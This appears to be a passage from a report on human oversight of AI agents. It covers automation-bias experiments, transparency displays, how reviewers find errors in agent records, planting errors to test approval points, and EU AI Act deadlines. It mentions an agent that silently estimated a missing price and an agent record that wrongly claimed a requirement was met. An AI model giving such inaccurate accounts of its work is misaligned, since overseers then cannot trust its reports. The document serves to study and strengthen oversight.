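| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
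| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference in the totals is statistically significant, but only barely under an exact test, which suits such small counts (p ≈ .049). The students' behavior supports the same conclusion. In the longer sessions, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check them. However, the longest sessions lasted about two hours, so we don't know whether seeing one failure would still make an employee careful months later.

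Practice with one type of failure may not help with another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes a second 2008 experiment, in which some of the 24 participants saw an aid fail to raise alarms. These participants later missed fewer problems that the aid hadn't reported, but they were just as likely to follow its wrong diagnoses. An employee who has seen the agent overlook duplicates may therefore be no better at noticing that it has merged two relatives. Training should include the mistakes that the approval point is meant to catch.

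The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The results are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students with earlier experience still followed the wrong advice. The review found the bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it either.

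### When it helps to show what the automation is doing

Another approach is to show people what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested this in three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear-plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what automatic controllers, interlocks and other small automatic functions were doing. The third didn't find the same benefits when software executed whole procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity.

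An AI agent is much more like the procedure software, because it works through a sequence of steps towards a goal. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to this type of automation.

Evidence from military decision aids is also mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading framework for showing people what a software agent is doing. Better displays improved performance only in some tests, and the evidence on situation awareness was thin, with small effects in one study and none in another. Designers had also applied the framework inconsistently, so a poor result may reflect a flaw in a particular display rather than in the framework. These findings don't justify hiding automation. The same report describes how the developers of the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX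 crashes deliberately designed it to work without pilots noticing.

Explaining how the system works before people start using it may help more. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments on avoiding collisions between ships. People followed an imperfect aid more and did better when the instructions explained which information it used. Showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit. The instructions improved overall performance, which doesn't establish that people became better at refusing wrong advice. Still, it takes little effort to tell the employee before the first run that the agent matches customers by surname and address.

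These results are consistent with the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved fewer harmful requests when the display explained the consequences. That display contained facts about one pending decision, whereas a general view of everything the agent is doing leaves the reviewer to find the important fact.

### Finding an error in the agent's record

Agents usually keep a record of their steps, and after a complaint the employee has to find the mistake in that record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

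In the first, participants used Magentic-UI to run several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this but still didn't get the correct answer, so even people who spot an error may need help to fix it.

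The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, 52% when shown a text linked to its sources, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

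For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the ordinary record and linked each one to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each version of the record, and half of the answers were wrong. The number of wrong answers they caught and correct answers they rejected can be calculated from the reported averages.

| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
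|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. They found the errors about 40 seconds sooner, though this could be due to chance, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The green check marks may be part of the reason, because the display also showed one when the agent's record wrongly stated that it had met a requirement. The researchers prepared the links and highlights by hand, and software that generates them might do worse.

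The employee at the mail-order company has an easier start because they know from Marta's complaint that something is wrong. With a good record, they could search for her customer number and see which rule matched her, which version of the table the agent used, and what the person who approved the list had on the screen.

### Planting errors to test approval points

None of these studies can tell a company how well its own reviewers do with its own requests. It can find out by planting known errors, as the vendor did with Anthropic's 1,053 testers. The errors should match what each approval point is supposed to catch:

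| Approval point | Planted error | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Task and permissions | The agent asks to delete records with no limit on their number | Set a limit |
| Findings | The list includes a mother and daughter as one customer | Correct the matching rule |
| Plan | The backup comes after the deletion | Change the order |
| Each action | The delete command lacks its date filter | Refuse |
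| Finished result | The cleaned table has lost 3,100 records instead of 1,200 | Hold the release |

A planted request must not run, even if the employee approves it. The safest way to ensure this is to pause the real run and have a separate test program, with no access to the live database, send the request. Before the test, someone who knows about the error in the request should check that the display contains enough information to find it. If it doesn't, the company needs a better display and would learn nothing about its reviewers from the test.

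The company should then measure three things at each approval point:

- Detection rate, counting corrections as well as refusals. Reviewers should also give a reason, because someone who refuses the delete command over a typing error hasn't noticed the missing filter.
- Wrongful refusals. A second person can go through the refusals of real requests and count the unjustified ones. It also helps to include some sound but unusual requests, such as deleting 3,000 old test accounts, to see whether reviewers simply refuse anything large.
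- Review time, from when the employee opens the request to when they answer it. Time that a request spends unread on someone's phone doesn't count.

An approval rate can't replace these measurements. In the earlier cost example with three prompts per run, one request in 600 was harmful. If two reviewers treat harmless requests alike, but one catches every harmful request and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by only 0.17 percentage points. A change in how many harmless requests reviewers refuse would easily hide that difference.

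A small test gives only a rough detection rate. The usual 95% margin of error for a measured rate p and n planted errors is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers catch 13.6% of planted errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points with 50 planted errors and ±2 with 1,053. So with 50, a company can learn that its reviewers miss most errors, but not whether a new display helps them catch slightly more. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 15% to 30%, it would need about 120 planted errors with each display. The formula also assumes that every answer is independent, but 50 answers from one employee mostly measure how well that employee catches errors.

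An employee who answers 60 requests a day, with one planted error per 100 requests, needs about 83 working days to encounter even 50 planted errors. Planting more would be faster, but people look harder when errors are common, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Bainbridge also warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. She cites a study in which people with a computer aid made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the aid only added to their work.

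To limit this problem, the company can tell employees that it runs such tests and reveal each planted error as soon as they answer. They then won't blame the agent for the error, and they get the experience of failure that helped the Berlin students. But later results will come from reviewers who have had this training, so the company has to keep up the training for the results to remain valid.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear a bad score have a reason to refuse too often. Reporting results by approval point instead of by person would reduce that pressure.

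### Rehearsing recovery without the agent

Planted errors test whether people refuse a bad request, but not whether they can repair the damage after approving one. For that, the company can set up a copy of the database in which the agent has already made a mistake, switch the agent off, and give the employee nothing but Marta's complaint. The trainer times each step:

1. The employee works out that the company deleted her record and that the agent was responsible.
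2. They block the agent's access to the database, including for any other run in progress.
3. They find the matching rule that caused the deletion, so that they don't treat Marta as a single unlucky case.
4. They restore everyone the rule wrongly removed. The trainer compares the result with a known list and checks that newer orders are intact.
5. They remove the remaining true duplicates by hand.

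If the company would always correct the rule and restart the agent, it can practise doing that as the last step instead. The other steps are still worth practising, because an agent restarted with the same rule would delete Marta again.

Bainbridge's advice on simulators applies to these exercises. A very simple simulator can teach a system's basic behavior, so the copy doesn't have to reproduce the whole shop. Trainers can't simulate unknown faults, but they can choose faults the trainee doesn't know about and teach general ways of tracking them down. The fault should change each time, perhaps to a stale table or a run that stopped after half the emails. How often to repeat the exercise is a guess, because the experiments on skill loss lasted hours, not months.

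### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. An agent that removes duplicate customer records would probably not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to provide these systems in a way that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the output. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

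These obligations don't apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

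Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, and awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it. The Berlin students were explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses, and many still followed a wrong one. Technical standards may eventually specify how to show that oversight works, but by October 2026 only one harmonized standard on quality management had appeared. A company that has to comply in December 2027 could start measuring its reviewers' detection rates now.
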